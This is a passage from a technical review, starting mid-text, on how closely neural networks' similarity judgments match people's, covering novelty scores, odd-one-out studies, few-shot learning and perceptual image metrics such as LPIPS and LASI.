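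But a novelty score needs at least the order of such distances, and two systems can agree on every triplet while ranking two strange items differently. Suppose people and a network both place two ordinary screwdrivers and an odd one at 0, 1 and 4 on a line. They place two ordinary spoons and an odd one a long way off, but the network spreads the spoons out ten times as much:

| Items | Positions of the ordinary ones | Position of the odd one | Odd one's distance to the nearest ordinary one |
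|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdrivers, for both | 0 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Spoons, for people | 1,000 and 1,001 | 1,003 | 2 |
| Spoons, for the network | 1,000 and 1,010 | 1,030 | 20 |

The network picks the same odd one out as people in all 20 triplets, for an accuracy of 100%. Yet the odd screwdriver is more novel than the odd spoon by people's distances and less novel by the network's. Arias-Castro's theorem doesn't apply because the gap between the screwdrivers and the spoons is large. If other objects filled the gap, chains of comparisons through them would link distances among the screwdrivers to distances among the spoons.

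To settle the order directly, we would have to ask whether the odd screwdriver differs more from an ordinary screwdriver than the odd spoon does from an ordinary spoon. We can't ask this with an odd-one-out question, because any two pairs in a triplet share an item. Ellenberg and Jain note that people also find it harder to compare pairs that don't share an item. For example, it is easier to say whether red is more like purple or green than whether red and green are more alike than a cow and a fish.

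Other kinds of data help somewhat. Ratings put all pairs on one scale, though people may use the scale inconsistently. The share of people who choose each answer also gives some indication of how large a difference is, until nearly everyone gives the same answer. Fitting a network to random triplets, however, can make its novelty scores worse, because simple fitting methods disrupt the near neighbours that the scores depend on.

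### What distances leave open

Even a perfect set of distances doesn't determine what is novel, most obviously because novelty also depends on the reference set. If we add one photograph of the spoon to the three screwdrivers in the toy case, the spoon's score drops from 0.56 to 0.20, and adding a second reduces it to zero. If every reference in each of two sets is within some small distance of one in the other, switching sets changes the distance to the nearest reference by no more than that amount. But a network's references may be a few hundred photographs, while a person can draw on everything they have ever seen.

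How strange something looks also depends on the category it is compared with. A metre-tall chess piece is strange among chess pieces but unremarkable among garden ornaments, even if its distances to all the chess pieces and ornaments stay the same. People may also allow for how much a category normally varies. Suppose a dog and a newly minted coin are equally far from the nearest example of their kind. A score that uses the raw distance would rate them equally novel, but people could find the coin very strange and the dog normal, because dogs come in many shapes and newly minted coins hardly vary.

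Two systems could share all their distances and still disagree about outliers if they use different scoring rules. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Lens Depth Function and k-Relative Neighborhood Graph*, tested a rule that scores an item by how often it is the odd one out when grouped with two others. They applied it to 200 points in two crescents, plus four outliers. The rule found the three outliers that were far from everything, but it ranked the fourth, which was between the crescents, among the most central points. A nearest-neighbour score would probably catch the fourth, because no other point is close to it. On 500 handwritten sixes mixed with ten images of other digits, the odd-one-out rule usually put only three to five of the ten among its top ten candidates.

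Sometimes the input doesn't contain the important difference. A standard example in discussions of conservative concepts is an AI system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. A burrito containing botulinum toxin can look exactly like a safe one. If their photographs are identical, a network gives them the same vector, so they get the same novelty score with any reference set and any rule. People comparing the photographs would also see no difference. The network could agree perfectly with people about appearance and still accept a burrito that anyone who knew about the poison would reject.

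More judgments of photographs wouldn't help. The operators could label a burrito with botulinum as a bad example, but a system that learns to avoid botulinum might still accept ricin or radioactive iodine. A more conservative system would compare burritos by their contents and how they were made, and would favor shop ingredients and ordinary cooking because earlier burritos were made that way. It would still need to weight these differences correctly, because a lethal amount of botulinum is a minute fraction of a burrito's mass, and two burritos could be almost identical in overall composition when only one is safe to eat.

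### Alignment and learning from a few examples

Even if alignment doesn't guarantee matching novelty scores, it might make a network easier to correct with a few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, analyse this as a communication problem. A teacher sees a new object and tells a student which of two familiar objects it is closer to. The student uses each answer to rule out locations for the new object in its own feature space. If the teacher's and student's spaces agree on every comparison, the number of answers needed to place an object among n others in d dimensions grows at least in proportion to d log n.

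If the spaces disagree on a fraction ε of comparisons, each answer is like a bit sent over a noisy line that flips it with probability ε. The useful information per answer is then

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the minimum number of answers grows in proportion to 1/C:

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
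| 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The formula is symmetric around 50%. A student that disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time, as long as it knows to do this. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predict a U-shaped relationship, in which very high and very low alignment both make learning faster than medium alignment does.

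They tested this on 491 existing vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people on six sets of images. The models had to learn the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from between 1 and 80 examples per class. The five most aligned models did far better than the five closest to average alignment, and the five least aligned also tended to beat the average ones. The same pattern appeared when the models classified unusual versions of familiar objects. With alignment measured by agreement on triplets, the average accuracies were:

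| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest average alignment | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen because they fool most models | 44.56% | 18.35% | 29.99% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 54.27% | 41.80% | 50.16% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40.31% | 29.85% | 37.04% |

Across all the models, how far a model's alignment was from the average predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per class. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged.

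The advantage of high alignment is fairly convincing, but the advantage of low alignment, the other half of the U, is less so. The theory puts the low point at 50% agreement, while the test measured each model's distance from the models' average alignment. If most of the models agree with people on more than half of the triplets, the theory predicts that more alignment is always better, and the success of the least aligned models needs another explanation. It might come from how particular models were built. The set included four BEiT models, all with very low alignment and very good few-shot learning, and four models could dominate a group of five.

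The formula also uses only the average rate of disagreement. In the example with 1,001 items, a rate of 0.3% gives 0.97 useful bits per answer, although answers about the strange item might be no better than guesses.

The benefit of very low alignment shouldn't extend to novelty scores. That benefit depends on examples that show the student how to reinterpret the teacher's answers, and a nearest-neighbour score has no such step. A network that disagreed with people on 90% of comparisons would tend to put things people find alike far apart, and nothing would correct its scores.

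Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give a closer analogy in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their student predicts the value of a new action directly from its similarity to actions it already knows. Under some simplifying assumptions, its error grows steadily as alignment falls, rather than following a U-shape. Errors in the similarities between new and known actions also hurt its predictions more than equal errors in the similarities among known actions. A nearest-neighbour novelty score depends entirely on similarities between new and known items. In their experiments, agents learned people's value judgments of actions described in text, and those with more human-like similarities learned better and took fewer harmful actions while learning. In a later summary, *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and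 Griffiths call alignment a prerequisite for learning human values, but a correlation can't show that it is necessary.

Alignment also helps when a machine teaches people. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had machine teachers reveal one labelled example of each class on a grid, and 480 people then labelled the rest. The researchers varied how much the teacher's arrangement of the items differed from the students'. A teacher with 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8 produced about the same results as a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3. The benefit was less clear when each class filled a column of the grid. In that layout, many people didn't give each item the label of its nearest example, and several filled the grid with tiling patterns instead.

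## Comparison studies: existing networks against human similarity judgments

The simplest way to study agreement is to compare people's similarity judgments with similarities computed from a network trained for another purpose. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, did this with six sets of 120 photographs: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10. Each pair got ten ratings, for 428,400 in all.

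Peterson and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of images by multiplying the matching entries of their vectors and adding up the products. Scores from VGG, the best of four networks trained on ImageNet labels, explained 58% of the variation in people's average ratings for animals but only 19% for furniture. The animals formed clear clusters and a sensible family tree in people's ratings but not in the network's scores.

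They then gave each entry its own weight, so that the similarity of images i and j became

s = w₁f₁(i)f₁(j) + w₂f₂(i)f₂(j) + …,

where f₁(i) is the first entry of image i's vector. They chose the weights that best predicted people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights. The share of variation explained rose in every set:

| Image set | Original vectors | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reliability of people's ratings |
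|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The results for new pairs look almost as good as people's own consistency allows, but the images in those pairs had also appeared in other pairs during fitting. When no image appeared in both fitting and testing, the average across the six sets rose from 0.37 to only 0.49, compared with 0.68 when images were shared. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a novelty score, which is for images the system hasn't seen.

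The weights also transferred badly. Weights fitted to animals explained 2% of the variation for furniture, and in all 30 combinations of two different sets, applying weights fitted to one set to the other did worse than no reweighting. Fitting the same weights to all six sets worked much better, raising the variation explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five sets explained 53% to 63% for the sixth. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, since the 63% for fruits is higher than weights fitted to fruits alone achieved.

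A second experiment gives better evidence that the reweighting captured something general. In it, 2,880 people learned to sort new images into categories by trial and error, and they learned more easily when the categories came from clustering the reweighted similarities instead of the original ones. The reweighted similarities may not be usable for a novelty score, though, because some weights could be negative, and then the similarities don't correspond to distances in any rescaled feature space. Requiring weights of zero or more would fix this.

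### What predicts agreement

Peterson and colleagues' four classifiers performed about equally well, so their study offered little evidence about why one network would match people better than another. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the THINGS odd-one-out choices to test a much wider range of networks. Across these networks, ImageNet classification accuracy was almost unrelated to odd-one-out accuracy, with a correlation of 0.099. The number of parameters didn't predict odd-one-out accuracy either.

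To separate the possible causes, they compared networks that differed in only one respect. Changing the architecture (how the layers are arranged) made little difference to odd-one-out accuracy. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, trained on the same labels in the same way, scored 50.4% and 51.7%, although they classified 73.6% and 80.8% of ImageNet images correctly. When a single architecture, ResNet-50, was trained with different objectives, odd-one-out accuracy ranged from 45.8% to 52.8%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed between about 77% and 78%.

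The type of training made an even larger difference. In this selection from their results, chance is 33.3% and the noise ceiling is about 67%:

| Network | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy, original vectors | Odd-one-out accuracy, after a linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Class labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 (cosine softmax) | Class labels | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
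| SimCLR | Matching and non-matching views of photographs | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Barlow Twins | Matching views only | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| Jigsaw | Rearranged pieces of photographs | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | Captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |

SimCLR is trained to represent two views of the same photograph similarly and views of different photographs differently. Barlow Twins, which is not trained to separate different photographs, agreed less with human similarity judgments than SimCLR did, even though it classified images slightly better.

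CLIP's result matters most for novelty detection. With its original vectors, CLIP agreed with people less often than AlexNet, a much older and weaker network. After the linear transformation fitted to human choices, it was almost seven points ahead. CLIP's vectors evidently contain a lot of the information people use, but the distances between them, which a novelty score would use, weight that information incorrectly.

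All the caption-trained networks reached about 60% to 61% after the transformation, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data alone would close the gap to the ceiling. They also noted that the last layers work best for odd-one-out choices among different objects, while intermediate layers of small networks work best for comparing distorted copies of one image.

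Agreement also varied by concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a model of human choices that describes objects on 45 dimensions, such as how animal-related they are. They kept only the triplets that this model predicted correctly and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why people paired two of the objects. Networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports-related and royal objects. For sports, networks trained on captions or on a private collection of about three billion labelled images did far better than the rest. This may be because people group objects such as a racket and a football helmet by what they are for, though they look nothing alike. The ranking of the networks changed from concept to concept, and caption-trained networks with their original vectors were among the worst for vehicles.

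### The same choice for different reasons

A network can also pick the same odd one out as people while relying on different properties. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) computed a VGG network's odd one out for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then fitted the same kind of model to these choices and to 4.7 million human ones. The models needed 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

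Two raters classed each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on captions, but still present.

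The two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched individual dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. Even well-matched dimensions differed in detail. For example, people's animal dimension was high for animals of all sorts, while the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice, and found that in a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

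Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, for instance, people might pair the cat and the dog because both are animals, while a network might pair them because both are furry. Their answers would be the same, so we couldn't tell the reasons apart. If we replaced the cat with a hairless one and the candelabra with a fur coat, people would still pair the two animals, but the network might pair the dog with the coat.

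*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how Du and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of analysis to models that answer questions. Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 objects, made by people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. For each of the three, they derived a 66-dimensional space. Many of the models' dimensions had a clear meaning, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' spaces agreed strongly with people's and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

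This is good evidence that language models organize objects broadly as people do. But a dimension that is easy to name may still not match a human one. The VGG network's animal dimension also seemed easy to name until Mahner and colleagues compared it, image by image, with the human animal dimension.

### Asking a model to rate rocks

Researchers can also measure similarity in a question-answering model in two ways, using either its answers about similarity or the distances between its internal vectors. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used the answers. They showed nine such models all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs and asked for a similarity rating from 1 to 9. For CLIP networks and ordinary image classifiers, they used distances between vectors. They then took four of the nine models, plus one CLIP network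 and one classifier, and for each placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space so that the distances between rocks followed the order of its similarities as closely as possible.

People had already rated the rocks on seven properties, and their similarity ratings had suggested an eighth dimension that may reflect shape. After rotating and stretching GPT-4o's space to match, Sanders and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The correlation for red–green hue was only 0.32, but rose to 0.80 when they gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions. The classifier's correlation for hue was 0.01.

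They also used each space to predict how people who had studied some of the rocks would sort 120 of them into ten categories:

| Source of the space | Mean correlation with people's dimensions | Variation in people's sorting explained |
|---|---|---|
| People's similarity ratings | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
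| CLIP | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 0.54 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's sorting better than people's own similarity ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model gives a less noisy version of human perception. This is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human similarity space noisy. When Sanders and colleagues added five more rated properties and let the weights vary, the gap nearly disappeared (92.8% against 92.1%).

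Qwen matched people's dimensions best on average but predicted their sorting much worse than GPT-4o did. The matching procedure could rescale each dimension separately, so it ignored how much each one contributed to the overall distance. The sorting predictions depended on these contributions, and a novelty score would too.

Predicting how people sort things is also different from predicting what they find novel. The sorting model adds up a rock's similarities to the known members of each category, where the similarity at distance d is e^(−cd) and c is a constant. The probability of a category depends on its total relative to the others. Adding the same amount a to every distance multiplies every similarity by e^(−ca), which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose c is 1 and there is one known granite and one known basalt. A rock at distances 1 and 2 from them has a 73% chance of being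 called granite, and so does a rock at distances 11 and 12, even though the second rock's nearest-neighbour novelty score is eleven times as high.

All of these question-answering models are now well behind the best available. The larger models in the study tended to agree with people more, with some exceptions, so newer models may agree more closely. But size and accuracy were poor predictors of agreement among the earlier image networks, so this needs testing.

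### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Networks can match people better after learning much less detailed categories. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found the directions in which CLIP's vectors for the ImageNet photographs varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along the first direction gave two classes, adding the second gave four, and adding the third gave eight. They then trained small networks from scratch to predict these classes.

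A network trained on eight classes matched the human similarity judgments in THINGS better than the same network trained on the usual 1,000. It was closer to people for 82% of the objects. It also scored higher than every ready-made network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, although that lead was not tested for statistical significance. Training on eight classes with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the total, still gave a better match than training on 1,000 classes with the full set.

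Splitting photographs by raw pixel patterns worked badly, so the classes had to be meaningful. Eight classes made by combining three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor) also beat the 1,000 classes, though they did slightly worse than the CLIP-derived ones.

Mehta and Bonner see this training as a way to make networks' perception more human-like without collecting human similarity judgments. But the THINGS triplets mostly test broad categories, so a network that separates those will do well. The training does little to make the network represent differences within a group. Even the hand-made distinction between small and large wouldn't help it recognize an extremely tiny screwdriver as strange, because every photograph in an ImageNet class got the same label. Mehta and Bonner agree that recognizing finer categories takes further learning.

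Broad and fine agreement also seem to have different consequences. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied how easily people understand the features that six vision networks use. They split each network's activity into thousands of separate features and showed people images that strongly activated a given feature. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

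Networks that agreed better with the THINGS similarities had more understandable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on each of three measures. Agreement on fine distinctions had no clear relationship with how understandable the features were. On the clicking task, the correlations were −0.41 for the NIGHTS data and 0.20 for the fine-grained part of Levels.

This is weak evidence because it comes from only six networks. The broad-category part of Levels gave positive correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, but they weren't statistically significant. Colin and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-grained agreement is high in most networks, and agreement that barely varies between networks can't predict much. Still, a network might become easier to understand through better broad categories without improving the near-neighbour distances that a novelty score uses.

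### Which pair is more alike?

*Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) presents a benchmark in which people compare two separate pairs, a comparison that odd-one-out questions don't allow. Each pair was two words, two images, or a word and an image. Each of 115 people answered 25 questions, for a total of 2,875 answers.

Seven text models, tested only on words, agreed with people 57% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models that handle both images and text agreed 52% to 57% of the time overall. These five did best on pairs of images, at 59% to 64%, and worst on pairs of words, where some scored below 50%. They were all versions of CLIP or the similar SigLIP, so their scores are weak evidence about the newest multimodal models.

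The scores are also hard to interpret because people barely agreed with each other. On the 161 questions that exactly two people answered, they agreed 52.8% of the time. If a share p of people would pick the first pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 52.8% when p is about 0.62, so if that estimate is right, no model could match more than about 62% of individual answers to such questions.

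Most of those 161 questions probably compared an image with a word, because Li and colleagues collected only 917 answers to 672 questions of that type but around ten answers to each of the others. The models' 52% to 56% on image–word questions is therefore closer to the best possible score than it looks. Li and colleagues treat the disagreement as real diversity in how people see similarity. Some of it may be, but many of the questions paired unrelated words at random, and people may have had no clear answer. They didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

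### Do capable models converge?

If capable networks converge on one way of representing the world, and people share it, networks might agree with people without being trained to. Ramidi and Scharp gather evidence for a shared structure across text, images, sound and brain activity. In one study they describe, Schnaus and colleagues matched image classes to words without any paired examples, by lining up the similarities among the classes with the similarities among the words. A small test with ten classes reached up to 100% accuracy. A larger version of the method correctly classified 51.1% of the photographs in a standard ten-class set, where guessing gives 10%.

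Other parts of the evidence are less convincing. One study found that word vectors correlated with brain responses to the same words, but only at 0.057 and 0.086. Ramidi and Scharp also treat a simple linear map between two feature spaces as evidence that their structure is nearly identical. But a linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so linearly related spaces can give very different similarities. Peterson and colleagues' reweighting was a very simple linear map, and it almost doubled the variation in human judgments that the network explained on new pairs.

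More capable networks did not consistently agree more with people in these comparisons. ImageNet accuracy barely predicted agreement in the 2022 study, and among caption-trained networks, the better classifiers agreed with people less when similarity was computed from their original vectors. The small network trained on eight classes agreed with people more than much more capable networks did. Networks do seem to share people's broad groupings, such as animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, but further progress won't necessarily bring their exact distances closer to people's.

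Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure exists but reject the "Platonic" conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead come from the methods that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. If networks agree because they all learned from records of the same ordinary things, we have little reason to expect them to agree about things that rarely appear in those records.

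### From ordinary images to unusual ones

High correlations over ordinary photographs can't settle whether networks and people find the same things strange, and some studies also process the data in ways that hide unusual images. Mehta and Bonner averaged each network's activity over all the photographs of an object, about 14 on average, before comparing it with people's judgments. A photograph of a bizarre chair would therefore make up about a fourteenth of the vector for "chair", and the network could put it in completely the wrong place with almost no effect on the score.

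A 2022 study by Jagadeesh and Gardner compared people's odd-one-out choices with similarities from networks and from brain activity, using both natural images and synthetic scrambled ones. Both the networks and the brain recordings distinguished the odd one out when it belonged to a different category, but neither distinguished natural images from scrambled ones. Most people would find a scrambled dog very strange. If a network places it close to ordinary dogs, a nearest-neighbour score will rate it as normal, however well the network's similarities match people's for intact objects.

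## Perceptual metrics trained on human comparisons of images

A neural network can represent two images as similar even when they look clearly different to people, such as a scrambled dog and an intact one. Engineers who compress, sharpen or generate pictures need a perceptual metric, a computed distance between two images that matches how different they look to people. Researchers have fitted some of these metrics to hundreds of thousands of choices people made when comparing images. But those choices nearly always involved close variants of one image or of one kind of object, while a novelty score may have to be computed for something unlike any of its references.

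### Why comparing pixels fails

The simplest distance between two images is the average squared difference between their corresponding pixels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that this treats the pixels as independent. For instance, a blurred photograph looks very different from the original, but the distance between them is small.

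Pixel distance can also be far too large. If a pattern of one-pixel-wide stripes, alternately black (0) and white (1), is moved sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches colour, so the average squared difference is 1, the largest possible. If the stripes are replaced with plain grey (0.5), each pixel changes by 0.5, so the average squared difference is 0.25. By this measure, a blank grey square is closer to the original stripes than the shifted stripes are.

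SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images by their brightness, their contrast and how well their patterns correlate. Identical images score 1. The moved stripes score close to −1 because the pattern in every window has reversed, while the grey square scores close to 0 because it has no pattern to correlate. So SSIM also wrongly rates the grey square as more similar to the original stripes than the moved stripes are. Zhang and colleagues note that its designers didn't intend it for shifted or warped images, although people often use it for them.

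### LPIPS, step by step

Zhang and colleagues' own metric, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares two images using the internal layers of a network already trained for another task, such as classifying photographs. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called channels, at each position in a grid over the image. LPIPS uses several layers, so it can detect both fine texture and larger patterns. The version built on the classifier AlexNet uses five layers with 1,152 channels in all.

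At each position, LPIPS scales the list of channels to length one, so that only the proportions between channels matter. It subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that channel, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over the positions in each layer and adds the layers together:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Pₗ) Σₚ Σₖ [wₗₖ (yₗₚₖ − y′ₗₚₖ)]²

Here Pₗ is the number of positions in layer l, yₗₚₖ is the scaled value of channel k at position p, and wₗₖ is the weight of that channel.

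Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position the first image gives the vector (3, 4) and the second gives (4, 3). Dividing each vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying them by weights of 1 and 0.5 gives −0.2 and 0.1, whose squares sum to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If both weights were 1, the total would be 0.08, which equals 2 × (1 − the cosine similarity of the two vectors).

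If the layer has 100 positions and the images match at the other 99, this difference adds only 0.0005 to the distance. A small detail that people would find very odd can therefore have almost no effect on the average.

To learn the weights, Zhang and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and show it an image and two altered versions of it. LPIPS computes the distance from the image to each version, and a small extra network uses the two distances to predict which version people will find closer. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The weights can't go below zero, because a larger difference in some channel shouldn't bring two images closer together. When LPIPS uses AlexNet, about half of the weights end up at exactly zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% in the last.

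### Half a million choices between damaged patches

The human choices come from BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset. Zhang and colleagues cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and made two damaged versions of each. Some of the damage came from ordinary operations such as blurring, shifting, compressing or adding noise, and the rest from 96 neural networks that reconstruct images imperfectly. People saw the original patch with both damaged versions and took about three seconds to choose the one closer to the original. A further test used the output of real software for enlarging images, deblurring video, adding colour and generating in-between video frames. BAPPS contains about 484,000 choices in total.

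The patches are small partly to keep people's attention on how the image looks. Someone who sees a whole photograph may instead judge what it shows, and different people may then judge different things.

Even when comparing small patches, a person can decide to care more about colour than sharpness. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a test of just-noticeable differences, which has a correct answer. People saw an original patch and a damaged one for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two were the same. They answered "same" for 27.9% of the damaged patches. A good metric should give the smallest distances to the pairs people called the same. Across many metrics, scores on this test and on the forced choices correlated at 0.928, so the choices don't seem to depend much on what people chose to focus on.

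A metric's score on each forced choice is the share of people who made the same choice. If four out of five people chose the first version, a metric that also chooses it scores 80%. Guessing scores 50% on average.

| Metric | Damage of the kinds used in training | Output of real software | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
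| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, all weights equal | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet with learned weights) | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, entirely retrained on the choices | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement over pixel distance comes from AlexNet's training as a classifier. Networks that learned without labels, for instance by reassembling cut-up photographs, did almost as well. Learning the channel weights from human choices added less than one point overall.

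Retraining all of AlexNet on people's choices brought its score close to people's for familiar kinds of damage, but on the output of real software it scored lower than it had before any training on those choices. The other two networks also did slightly worse there after full retraining than with learned weights alone. Training a network to fit people's judgments of some images more closely can therefore make it fit their judgments of others less well, even when both sets consist of small, slightly spoiled patches.

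The scores for people are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues estimate them as the chance that two randomly drawn answers to the same question agree. With five answers per question, the same person's answer is drawn twice a fifth of the time, which always counts as agreement. Excluding those draws lowers the overall figure for people from 73.9% to about 67%, below the score for LPIPS.

### Better classifiers, worse metrics

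Zhang and colleagues concluded that features good for one visual task tend to be good for others. Among AlexNet-type networks, agreement with people about distorted image patches correlated at 0.64 with classification performance. This suggests that perceptual metrics should improve on their own as classifiers improve.

In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of the BAPPS patches. As classification accuracy increased, agreement with people about similarity rose at first, then fell. The best perceptual metrics were networks that classified only about 20% to 40% of the images correctly. Zhang and colleagues had tested early, fairly weak classifiers, so the two results don't really conflict.

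A 6-layer ResNet scored 69.1% on BAPPS, and a 200-layer one scored 67.6%, about the same as a 3-layer version whose classification accuracy was 45 points lower. Stopping the 200-layer network's training after a few passes through the photographs raised its score to 69.5%. Kumar and colleagues got the highest score, 70.2%, by stopping a 6-layer network's training early and comparing patches by the network's average activity over each whole patch. That equals the best result Zhang and colleagues got by training on BAPPS itself, although this network was not trained on any human choices.

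Kumar and colleagues looked for the cause and ruled out most of the obvious candidates:

- Better ways of computing the distance raised the scores, but agreement still fell as accuracy rose.
- The better classifiers weren't hiding better features in one particular layer. Even their best layer did worse than the best layer of a weaker network.
- Networks with low scores didn't rely more on fine detail to classify images.
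- Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between the 6-layer and 200-layer networks without closing it.

Kumar and colleagues measured how far apart each network placed the more and less damaged patches. Networks with a larger gap didn't agree with people more, and in the 200-layer network, the gap stayed about the same through training while agreement declined. These results count against the natural explanation that a classifier learns to ignore damage because it should still classify a blurred dog as a dog.

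The same pattern appears in vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches that all exchange information. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) correlated each network's distances with people's quality ratings on TID2013, a collection of 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Larger transformers agreed with people less. Training on the same images more times also lowered agreement, as did stronger augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). Using ten times as many different images made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same.

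Augmentation trains a network to give an altered copy of an image the same label as the original, so it could plausibly reduce agreement with people about distortions. But the study uses only 25 original photographs and compares only the networks' final outputs, whereas LPIPS also uses earlier layers, which may keep more information about the surface of an image.

These differences are also modest. On BAPPS, the metric scores 1.5 points out of 100 lower with the 200-layer ResNet than with the 6-layer one. An engineer who switches to a stronger classifier for anomaly detection might lose a little agreement with people about blur or scratches, but may well gain more from better recognition of objects.

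### A metric with no network at all

If LPIPS works because of what its network has learned about the world, a method without that knowledge should do much worse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) introduces such a method, LASI, which needs no training data. LASI goes through an image pixel by pixel and predicts each value as a weighted sum of 12 nearby values that came earlier. For each pixel, it finds the 12 weights that best predict the part of the image already covered, with closer pixels counting more. The distance between two images is the distance between their lists of weights at each pixel, averaged over all pixels.

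The multipliers describe the local pattern regardless of its exact position. In the striped example, the same multipliers work before and after the stripes move, so the distance between the two striped images is close to zero. The grey square needs different multipliers, so LASI handles this example correctly, while pixel distance and SSIM both get it wrong.

Its scores on the six BAPPS test sets average 68.4%, against 68.9% for AlexNet with equal weights. On just-noticeable differences, it was better than LPIPS at separating pairs people called the same from the rest when the damage was ordinary (55.9%, against 51.9% for LPIPS with learned weights and 46.9% without), but worse when neural networks had made the damage. Each metric also has blind spots that the other can expose.

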